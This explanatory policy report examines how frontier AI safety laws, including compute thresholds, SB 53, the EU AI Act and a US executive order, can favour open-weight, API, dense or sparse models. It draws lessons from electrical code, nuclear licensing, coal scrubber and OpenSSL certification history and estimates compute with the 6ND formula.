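# How frontier AI safety standards can favour particular technical architectures

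## What is a frontier AI safety standard, and how can its form favour one kind of model?

A frontier AI safety standard is a set of requirements for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is meant to prevent severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The first such rules date from 2023. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had adopted laws of this kind, and the US federal government had set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

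The same safety requirement can be easy for one developer to meet and impossible for another. Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Developers also range from companies with billions in revenue and large legal departments to those with a few dozen staff. A safety rule can therefore push the industry towards one way of distributing, training or building AI, whether or not its drafters intended that.

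A frontier model is generally one at or near the most capable level of its time, but there is no agreed cutoff, and laws set different thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, includes any general-purpose model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Regulators more often rely on computing power, revenue or spending, which a company can count.

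### What counts as a standard

In engineering and in EU law, a standard is a technical specification from a recognised body. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A product that complies with one has a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks the product breaks the law has to prove it. The AI standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems, a legal category separate from frontier models. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, also allows standards for general-purpose models.

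Most frontier rules take other forms. California's SB 53 is a statute. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's binding duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

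The US federal scheme is also voluntary on paper. It rests on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the order nonetheless sets up considerable machinery, including classified benchmarks and a government-run review window. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic. A developer considering declining a voluntary test therefore knows that the government also has compulsory tools. Statutes, codes, technical standards and nominally voluntary frameworks thus all count as standards when asking who gains and who loses.

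### Four forms of rule

Every standard needs a trigger (a test that decides which models or companies it covers) and a set of duties for them. The four forms differ in which of these they specify and how.

A compute threshold is a trigger set at a fixed amount of training computation. The amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The figure in a law is the total for the whole of training, not the number per second. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. In the EU, the strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 FLOP.

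An evaluation-based rule depends on the results of tests of a model's dangerous capabilities or safeguards. Under Executive Order 14409, officials measure models' hacking ability on a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

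Process-based rules prescribe how a developer manages risk but don't set scores that its model must reach. The safety chapter of the EU code is the main example. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws on that chapter and illustrates its contents, which include methods for monitoring a model after release, independent outside assessors, and a clear allocation of responsibility for risk inside the company.

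Under a disclosure-based rule, a developer must publish information or report it to government. SB 53 mostly takes this form. The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

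Laws mix these forms. SB 53 uses a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP as its trigger, but it also regulates process by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that they set out largely the same duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. They differ much more in which models and companies they cover, so much of the dispute over winners and losers is about triggers.

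### Three senses of technical architecture

Engineers usually use "architecture" to mean a model's internal design. Here the word also covers how a developer trains a model and how the model reaches users, because safety standards can affect those too.

Distribution comes first because it causes the sharpest differences. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer this term to "open-source" because many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code. The alternative is to keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

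Training has several stages, and developers combine them in different proportions. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks that are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's weights using additional data. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can give a small model some of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. A law that counts computation has to specify which of these stages count. Under SB 53, a developer adds the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run.

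The last sense is how a model is built. A dense model uses all its weights on every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model routes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts", so it needs fewer operations than a dense model of the same total size. Models also differ in how they reason. Many write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or a second model can read those steps. Other designs do some or all of that work in internal numerical states that nobody can read directly. A standard that required developers to monitor a model's written reasoning would put these designs at a disadvantage.

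### Three kinds of developer

Arguments about these rules often refer to publishers of open weights, API providers, and incumbents, meaning the established large developers. These groups overlap. Google is an incumbent that sells access to its Gemini models through an API and publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Meta was already one of the world's largest companies when it released its Llama models as open weights.

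Evidence that a rule helps API providers doesn't show that it helps incumbents, or vice versa. A start-up that offers an API and doesn't publish its weights may gain from a rule that hampers open release and still struggle to pay for compliance. A rich company that publishes its weights can afford to comply, but the same rule hampers its releases.

### How the form of a rule creates an advantage

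A standard can favour one kind of model most directly through its trigger, the rule that decides which models it covers, because the trigger can include some developers' models but not their rivals'. In August 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the unpublished federal framework defined a covered frontier model as closed-source, which excluded open-weight models. Nine days later PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that officials planned to cover the most capable open models too. A trigger can also single out a training method. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models, which legislators later dropped. CSIS observes that this tier might have missed small, powerful models made by other techniques.

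Compliance costs are a second way that a standard can favour one kind of model. Reading the law, writing the safety framework and keeping records take about as much work at a small developer as at a large one, so they use up a larger share of a small developer's budget. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million for the bill, with the stated aim of avoiding over-burdening smaller start-ups. The final law sets the threshold at $500 million. It can also be harder for outsiders to learn what a rule contains. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes how the White House previewed its framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

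The remaining route is a feasibility gap, where one kind of developer can meet a duty and another cannot, however much it spends, because of how its model is distributed or built.

A rule can favour a technology in any of these ways without naming it. The European Commission, in its request for standards on high-risk AI, described such standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based" and expected them to help companies, particularly small ones, compete on equal terms. Neutral wording prevents open favouritism but does not guarantee a neutral effect, as an invented rule can show.

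### One rule, worked through

Suppose a law requires the developer of a frontier model to be able to withdraw it from use within 24 hours. The text contains nothing about weights, APIs or company size.

A standard's effect depends first on its trigger, which determines the models it covers. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the rule would miss a capable model that a developer had distilled with much less computation, even if that model were just as dangerous. If the legislature also required $500 million in revenue, a small laboratory with a model above the threshold would be exempt too. If the rule covered only models that a company offers as a service, it would exempt downloadable weights and apply only to API providers.

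To comply with the rule, developers within its scope need staff on call at all hours, a tested shutdown procedure, and agreements with any cloud company that hosts the model. If this costs $3 million a year, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion and 10 per cent for one that takes in $30 million. Small developers are therefore at a disadvantage, but this is partly offset because some costs grow with size. A large provider that switches off a popular model, for example, interrupts far more customers.

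A developer that publishes its model's weights may be unable to comply at all. An API provider can revoke its customers' access and stop its servers. A publisher of weights can delete the files from its own page and shut down any copy it hosts, but copies on other people's machines keep running. Özcan and colleagues note that people can go on copying and redistributing published weights indefinitely. As evidence that licence terms offer little help, they cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. A developer under the invented rule would have to keep its weights private or stay below the trigger. Although the rule never mentions open weights, it would amount to a ban on them for covered models.

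California nearly adopted a rule like this. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". But the bill's definition covered only training, and models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A developer that published its weights could therefore have complied by being able to stop its own training runs and hosted copies. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of this "kill switch" among the provisions that opponents misdescribed.

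Those few words close the feasibility gap but reduce safety, because the duty no longer applies to the copies that would be hardest to stop. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an even milder requirement, that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The enacted SB 53 contains no such duty. According to CSIS, the newer bills in Illinois, Michigan and New York have no shutdown requirement either.

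Governments may still want a model withdrawn. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists model recalls among the enforcement actions open to the European Commission from 2 August 2026. A recall could stop the developer of an open-weight model from distributing more copies, but it could not bring back those already downloaded. The US directive on Anthropic's models had a practical effect because Anthropic controlled who could use them.

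### Unequal burdens and unjustified ones

A withdrawal rule is not necessarily unfair to developers who publish their models' weights. They cannot comply because nobody can recall the copies, but that is also a reason for a regulator to worry about what they release. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the developer cannot fix a flaw in copies it does not control. Özcan and colleagues conclude that the decision to publish weights should depend on an assessment of each model's risk. On that view, a heavier burden is right for a model that could give real help to someone making a pathogen, but pointless for one that could not.

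An unequal burden is unjustified when the difference in risk does not support it, or when the duty would do little to reduce the risk. Judging this takes evidence about both burden and risk. The burden is what compliance costs each kind of developer and what users lose if a developer decides not to publish. PYMNTS notes that banks and retailers value open models because they can host them privately and control where their data goes. Evidence of the risk was limited when Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025. They acknowledged that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred, but argued that waiting for proof of harm could be a serious mistake.

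The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. A model adds little danger if the information it provides is already in a library. SB 53 reflects this by excluding from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer can therefore cite textbooks and websites to show that its model adds nothing new, but not a rival's open-weight model that anyone can already download, even though that model may be the nearest substitute for a person with bad intentions.

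## What did earlier standards do to rival technologies?

Regulators can write a design standard, which prescribes the means, or a performance standard, which prescribes the result. For the pipes around electrical wires, a building code might list the materials electricians may use, or it might set how long a pipe must withstand a fire and leave the material open. A design standard shuts out whatever it doesn't list, including products invented later. A performance standard can also favour one technology over another, even though it looks fairer to newcomers, because someone has to choose what to measure and how to test it.

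Four cases from American regulation concern a choice between technologies, unlike the studies of privacy law that measure market concentration. The cases come from electrical wiring, nuclear power, coal and encryption.

### Steel, plastic and the electrical code

The National Electrical Code is a set of rules for wiring buildings safely. A private body, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), revises it every three years. Its members include manufacturers, an electricians' union, builders and testing laboratories. Many legislatures turn the code into law. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), a lawyer said that 26 states had adopted it word for word and 19 with amendments.

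The code worked as a design standard for conduit, the piping that protects wires inside walls and floors, because it listed the permissible types. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, asked the NFPA to add a flexible plastic (polyvinyl chloride) tube that competed with metal conduit. The Department of Justice and FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed when the dispute reached an appeals court, recounts what followed. The expert panel responsible for conduit approved the tube in December 1979, subject to a vote of the members at their 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube & Conduit, which made steel conduit, then agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members who would vote against the tube. Allied itself paid the dues and expenses of 155 people.

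The NFPA had about 31,500 members, and any who had belonged for 30 days could vote at the meeting on 20 May 1980. Allied's recruits included executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Together the steel companies controlled 230 votes, and the plastic tube lost by 394 to 390.

Carlon appealed within the association, lost, and sued in 1981. A jury found that packing the meeting had been a material factor in keeping the tube out of the code, had "subverted" the association's consensus process, and had unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, which US competition law triples. The trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought Allied had in effect been lobbying lawmakers, which competition law allows even when the aim is to hurt a rival. An appeals court ruled for Carlon, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision seven to two in June 1988, according to Ballotpedia's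 *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*.

The steel companies had a commercial motive, but they did not make up the hazard. Allied's lawyer told the Court that there was scientific evidence that the plastic was dangerous in a fire, and Justice Antonin Scalia observed that the jury had found the companies' safety fears sincere. The NFPA's directors still had doubts when they refused Carlon an interim amendment. The code finally allowed the tube in 1984, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. Carlon won because of how the steel companies had excluded its product, and the verdict did not settle whether the product was safe.

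A company can also use a code against a rival after the vote, by controlling how people interpret it. The competition authorities' brief cites a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for the anticompetitive acts of members who spoke in its name. Carlon's lawyer said that competitors in that case had put out a false interpretation of the society's code that made a rival's product impossible to sell.

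The closest parallel in AI is the writing of technical standards, such as the EU's harmonised standards. A company with a large policy staff can send people to every meeting, and a small developer of open-weight models usually can't. According to the brief, private bodies had produced 32,000 American standards, so such opportunities are common. The parallel is weaker for statutes such as California's SB 53. Competition law permits a company to lobby a legislature for a rule against open weights, so a rival would have no claim like Carlon's. Even Carlon recovered damages only for sales it lost in places where governments had not made the code law.

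### Nuclear rules written around water

In nuclear power, existing rules put newer designs at a disadvantage without a campaign like the one that kept plastic out of the electrical code. Most American power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel, while rival designs use gas, molten salt or liquid metal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two older licensing routes, a two-step process in Part 50 of the federal rulebook and a one-step process in Part 52. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes both as largely tailored to large light-water plants and adds that many newer designs do not fit them neatly. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the agency had developed its requirements mainly to handle applications for light-water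 reactors.

A developer with a different design can ask the NRC to exempt it from requirements that make no sense for that design, but it has to justify each request. It may also find that no rule covers the safety question that matters for its reactor. For example, one NRC rule limits the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) when a reactor loses its coolant. This is a performance standard, since the designer can choose any cooling system that keeps the cladding below the limit. But the rule applies only to light-water reactors, and some molten-salt reactors have no cladding because their fuel is dissolved in the salt. The developer of such a reactor must agree with the regulator on another way to show that it would survive a similar accident, while a light-water applicant can use a test that both sides have known for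 decades.

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write a "technology-inclusive" alternative. The commission affirmed the result, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, more than a year before the end-of-2027 deadline, and the rule took effect on 29 April. Under Part 53, developers use risk analysis to work out many of the safety requirements for their own design. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), another law firm's summary, calls it less prescriptive than the older routes, which remain open. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that gas-cooled and molten-salt designs will be able to use it without needing many exemptions. NRC officials expect it to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps to halve the cost of applying.

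Those savings are forecasts. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) notes that nobody could apply under Part 53 before it took effect. The older rules may also change, since K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) places Part 53 within a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations that a presidential order set in motion. The size of the original bias is also unclear. Light-water reactors dominated the applications, and the rules developed around them. But utilities' experience with water-cooled plants and an existing fuel supply would have favoured those plants under any rules, so their dominance is poor evidence of how much the licensing system held back the alternatives.

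AI rules contain similar assumptions when their drafters have the current leading products in mind, such as models that run on their developers' servers. A developer with a different kind of model then has to argue about how each duty applies to that model. The consequences are milder than in nuclear power, because a reactor cannot operate without a licence, while SB 53 lets a developer release a model without prior permission. But correction may come too late. The NRC took about seven years to bring a rule into force after Congress instructed it to, and AI developers would replace their models many times in that period.

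### How a percentage favoured the scrubber

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which harms people's lungs and causes acid rain. In the 1970s an American power company could cut these emissions in two main ways. It could buy low-sulphur coal, much of which came from western states. Or it could install a scrubber, a chemical plant that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas, and keep burning high-sulphur coal from mines in the East and Midwest.

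The first federal standard for new coal plants, from 1971, treated the two methods alike. It set a ceiling of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units (BTU) of heat in the coal, and companies could choose how to meet it. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to also require new plants to cut emissions by a percentage of what the untreated fuel would have released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) implemented this in 1979, keeping the ceiling and requiring plants to remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, or at least 70 per cent if the remaining emissions were low enough.

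Suppose one plant burns eastern coal that would release 10 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU if untreated. Its scrubber removes 90 per cent, so the plant emits 1 pound and complies. A second plant burns western coal that releases only 0.8 pounds untreated. The second plant is cleaner and would have met the 1971 standard, but it is illegal under the 1979 standard's percentage requirement because it removes no sulphur dioxide.

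The regulation was a performance standard and did not name the scrubber. Smith and Randle, in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, a 1981 defence of the standard, stress that neither the proposal nor the final text required any specific technology. However, the standard's metric gave credit for removing sulphur but not for choosing a lower-sulphur fuel.

The mines that sold high-sulphur coal gained, because a power company that had to buy a scrubber anyway had little reason to pay for shipping coal from the West. In a 1984 magazine article, the economist Robert Crandall called the amendment a form of "regional protectionism" and wrote that it had eliminated the incentive for Midwestern utilities to import western coal. The best-known account of the episode, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), grew out of an article in the *Yale Law Journal*. The article put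 the cost to the public at tens of billions of dollars, for environmental goals that the country could have reached more cheaply. It also argued that some of the most populous areas would end up with dirtier air than if the EPA had kept its old policy.

A stricter standard could have that effect because it covered only new and modified plants. Scrubbers made new plants more expensive, so companies had a reason to keep older, dirtier ones running for longer. *Learning from the Clean Air Act's Tragic Flaw*, a Power Magazine commentary about a later book on the Act, calls this exemption for existing plants the Act's "tragic flaw".

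Smith and Randle, who had both worked in the EPA's research office, thought that Ackerman and Hassler had criticised the wrong version of the standard. Ackerman and Hassler's figures came from the EPA's 1978 proposal, which would have required 90 per cent removal everywhere. The agency relaxed this requirement for low-sulphur coal before it issued the final standard. It projected that in 1995 the final standard would cut emissions east of the Mississippi by 1.66 million tons compared with the 1971 standard, while the 1978 proposal would have cut them by 0.96 million. It also projected a fall of about 3 per cent in the Midwest, where Ackerman and Hassler had predicted an increase.

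These were model results, and Smith had managed one of the EPA's studies of the standard. The Midwestern figure also depended on a new, cheaper kind of scrubber staying cheap. Smith and Randle acknowledged that Midwestern emissions could rise slightly if its cost rose to that of the older kind. A federal appeals court upheld the standard as reasonable in 1981, though that doesn't mean it was the best one available.

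The defenders' own figures suggest that the percentage requirement achieved little. The EPA had also considered a lower ceiling that left companies free to combine clean coal and scrubbing. Smith and Randle reported that it would have cost almost the same, and that emissions would have differed by 200,000 tons, less than the model's margin of error. The defenders also argued that the percentage requirement was easier to enforce, because the new standard required instruments that measured a plant's exhaust continuously, whereas a company that relied on clean coal could show compliance only through occasional samples of its fuel. But a regulator could have put the same instruments on every plant and used them to enforce a ceiling.

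A safety test for AI could repeat the mistake. Suppose a regulator took the dangerous requests that a model would answer without safeguards and measured the share that its safeguards block. An API provider with a very knowledgeable model and a good filter would score well. A developer that had removed the dangerous material from its training data, leaving its model with little to reveal, would score badly for the same reason as the plant that burned western coal. A test of the danger that remains on release would treat the two approaches equally.

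Such a test is harder to build for AI than for coal, because no instrument can measure how dangerous a model is the way one can measure sulphur dioxide in a chimney. The exemption for old plants also has only a partial parallel in AI. Coal plants run for decades, while an API provider normally replaces its models within a year or two. Downloaded weights are more like coal plants, because people can keep using them for as long as they like.

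### The market for dry scrubbers

The sulphur standard also helped a new technology. Most scrubbers in the 1970s were wet, meaning that they washed the exhaust with a liquid and left a sludge. Engineers had begun to develop dry scrubbers, which leave a powder and cost less but were not expected to remove as much sulphur. The EPA's 1978 proposal would have ruled out dry scrubbers by requiring 90 per cent removal at every plant. The final version set a lower percentage for low-sulphur coal, which allowed plants burning that coal to use them.

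Power companies responded quickly. Smith and Randle reported in 1981 that utilities had started building three full-scale plants with dry scrubbers, and that manufacturers were advertising the equipment in the trade press. They put the capital cost of the final standard at $48 billion between 1983 and 2000, $34 billion less than the 1978 proposal would have cost and only $8 billion more than the 1971 standard. The EPA also set more flexible limits for plants trying other promising methods, up to a total of 15,000 megawatts of new coal capacity.

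The standard's strictness and its variable percentage both seem to have mattered. Companies that burned western coal had not needed scrubbers under the 1971 ceiling, but this standard was strict enough that they had to buy some kind of scrubber. The new kind could compete for their business because the percentage could vary. The evidence is early and comes from the standard's defenders, so it shows that a market had opened but not how large it became.

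*Clean Air and the Politics of Coal*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that standards based on the best available equipment create some pressure to innovate, since a better device can lead regulators to raise the requirement. But a company that already meets the requirement has no reason to do more, or to rethink its whole production process.

For open-weight AI, the equivalent of the dry scrubber would be a safeguard that still works after a user fine-tunes the model. A standard that required such safeguards could create demand for research into them, if a new technique might plausibly meet it. If only a model behind an API could meet the standard, developers of open-weight models would have no technique to invest in.

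### One approved version of OpenSSL

The last case depends on the test procedure. FIPS 140-2, which the US government published in 2001, sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and decrypt data. Federal agencies and their contractors generally have to use validated modules. Commercial laboratories test the modules, and a joint programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner issues the certificates. Each certificate covers one version of a module on specified combinations of processor and operating system.

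OpenSSL is a free encryption library whose source code anyone can read and change. Agencies were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in some cases millions, on competing proprietary products, according to Computerwoche's *OpenSSL security validation encryption tool uncertain*. A medical logistics programme at the Defense Department chose OpenSSL in 2001 and sponsored its validation, which took far longer than the usual year or less. *Case Study* (Wheeler, 2013), a history written for a defence research institute, attributes the delay to validators having to examine source code when they were used to hardware and finished programs, and to competing vendors challenging the application.

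The programme issued a first certificate on 19 January 2006 and withdrew it four days later. It issued a second on 21 March and suspended it in June, after questions about how the module interacted with outside software. On 14 July its website listed the certificate as revoked. Route Fifty's *Status of OpenSSL FIPS certification shifts again* (2006) reported that the following week the listing changed back to suspended. A third certificate, issued on 6 February 2007, finally gave agencies a version they could use.

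OpenSSL's open code worked against it during FIPS certification. John Weathersby, who led the institute that managed the application, told Route Fifty's *Open Source encryption module loses FIPS certification* (2006) that rivals could search the public source code for faults to report. OpenSSL's developers could not inspect proprietary products in the same way. Weathersby had an interest in the outcome, and the rivals' objections may have been sound. NIST would not give its reasons, saying that such information is often proprietary.

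A worse problem emerged later in 2007, when a programmer at another company found that the module's random numbers, on which encryption depends, were far more predictable than they should have been. The error was in a self-test that the module ran for FIPS purposes. OpenSSL's developers had patches ready, but nobody could change validated code without the programme's approval. Route Fifty's *Flaws found in OpenSSL encryption module* (2007) reported that federal users could either keep running flawed software or fix it and fall out of compliance.

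The same freeze applied to proprietary modules, whose vendors also had to wait for approval before they could fix a validated version. Their customers could not have altered the code anyway, but OpenSSL's users lost one of the main advantages of open software, the freedom to change it. NIST's *OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, the certificate for a later version, forbids any "additions, deletions or alterations" to the source files, so an agency that improved the code would no longer have a validated module.

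Free software also had nobody to pay for testing. The government had assumed that vendors would pay and recover the cost through their prices, but OpenSSL was free. Any organisation could use the finished certificate, so each one waited for another to pay for it. The next big update began only when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid to validate it on two platforms. More than a dozen sponsors eventually joined. Validation began in January 2011 and took 18 months instead of the planned 12, partly because the developers added new algorithms late. With the sponsors' pooled money, the certificate covered 63 platforms by August 2013.

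So FIPS 140-2 delayed OpenSSL but did not exclude it. Wheeler reports that by 2013 most FIPS validations were said to be based on OpenSSL, because companies built their own products on its code. The freeze has continued under the successor standard, FIPS 140-3. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider*, the project's list of security flaws in 2026, shows version 3.1.2 with a FIPS 140-3 certificate until March 2030. Version 3.1.8 fixed a flaw that could leak information through the time the software takes to sign data. The project advises users of the validated module to avoid making such signatures where an attacker could be running in the same data centre.

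An AI test tied to one model version would create the same problem for open-weight models, since every fine-tuned copy is a new version. FIPS 140-2 bound only federal agencies and their contractors, so everyone else could use OpenSSL while it had no certificate. A rule that applied when a developer released a model would leave open-weight developers no such users while they waited for approval. Pooled funding could work for AI too, if several companies that build on the same open model shared the cost of testing it. A regulator would also have a stronger reason to insist on a new test, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that the original model passed with, whereas the 2007 OpenSSL patch repaired a known fault.

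## Which models does a compute threshold catch, and would a company-size test do better?

The sulphur standard favoured scrubbers because of what the EPA chose to measure. For AI, legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany have mostly chosen to measure training computation, which also favours some designs over others. A developer whose design needs fewer operations can stay below the threshold with a model as capable as one above it.

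### Counting the operations

Few developers publish a FLOP total, but anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate it with a short formula:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (also called weights) the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once.

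Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, is a dense model, so N is the full 405 billion. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under California's 10^26. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, has more parameters in total, 671 billion. But it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

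6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's training compute was a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same data, six times the threshold. Llama crossed the threshold after about 4 trillion tokens, whereas DeepSeek could have trained on 45 trillion before reaching it.

A sparse model is usually weaker than a dense one with the same total number of parameters, so comparing it with an imaginary dense version exaggerates the advantage. Llama is a fairer comparison. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the computation. The EU threshold therefore separates two open-weight models of similar ability because of how their developers built them. Developers already have a strong reason to prefer sparse designs,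 which save money, and the threshold adds a smaller one.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and by the operations each performed per second. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining. Dividing its total compute by that figure gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, a believable rate for the chips it used, so the two methods agree. At the same efficiency and DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million and one of 10^26 about $160 million. A well-funded start-up can afford the smaller run, but few can afford the larger one.

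### Where the lines stand

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter category for models with systemic risk.

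The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many businesses and people in the EU use it. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore not presumed to belong to the category, but the Commission could still designate it. This lets officials correct for efficient designs but leaves developers less certain about whether their models will be covered.

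California's SB 53 has no equivalent of either procedure. Anyone who has trained a model above its 10^26 compute threshold, or begun to, is a frontier developer. National Law Review explains that a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales pass that amount in March does not become large until the following January. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, which added that outside analysts believed only a few models then exceeded the compute threshold.

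New York changed its trigger before the law took effect. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models above 10^26 FLOP that also cost more than $100 million in compute, and it included the tier for distilled models. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. Illinois now has a frontier law too, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the Washington think tank AEI, counts three states with such laws.

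California has not changed its own figures, partly because legislators made them hard to change. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final version, the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations to the legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this.

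A bill may overtake that review. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). It would apply its strongest requirements to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, it would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25.

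### What goes into the total

When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, it hardly mattered which training stages they counted, because pretraining used about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages' share at 10 to 20 per cent and rising, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

Reinforcement learning adds compute that 6ND doesn't count, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can be trained on them. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token. If DeepSeek had used V3 to generate 10 trillion tokens of attempts and then trained it on all of them, that would have added 8 operations per parameter per token, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would have nearly doubled but stayed below 10^25.

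California's list of what counts includes this work and, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes, any "other material modifications". The EU's count covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. A recital to the AI Act gives as examples pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. California's list does not mention synthetic data, so a developer there could argue that producing it is a separate activity.

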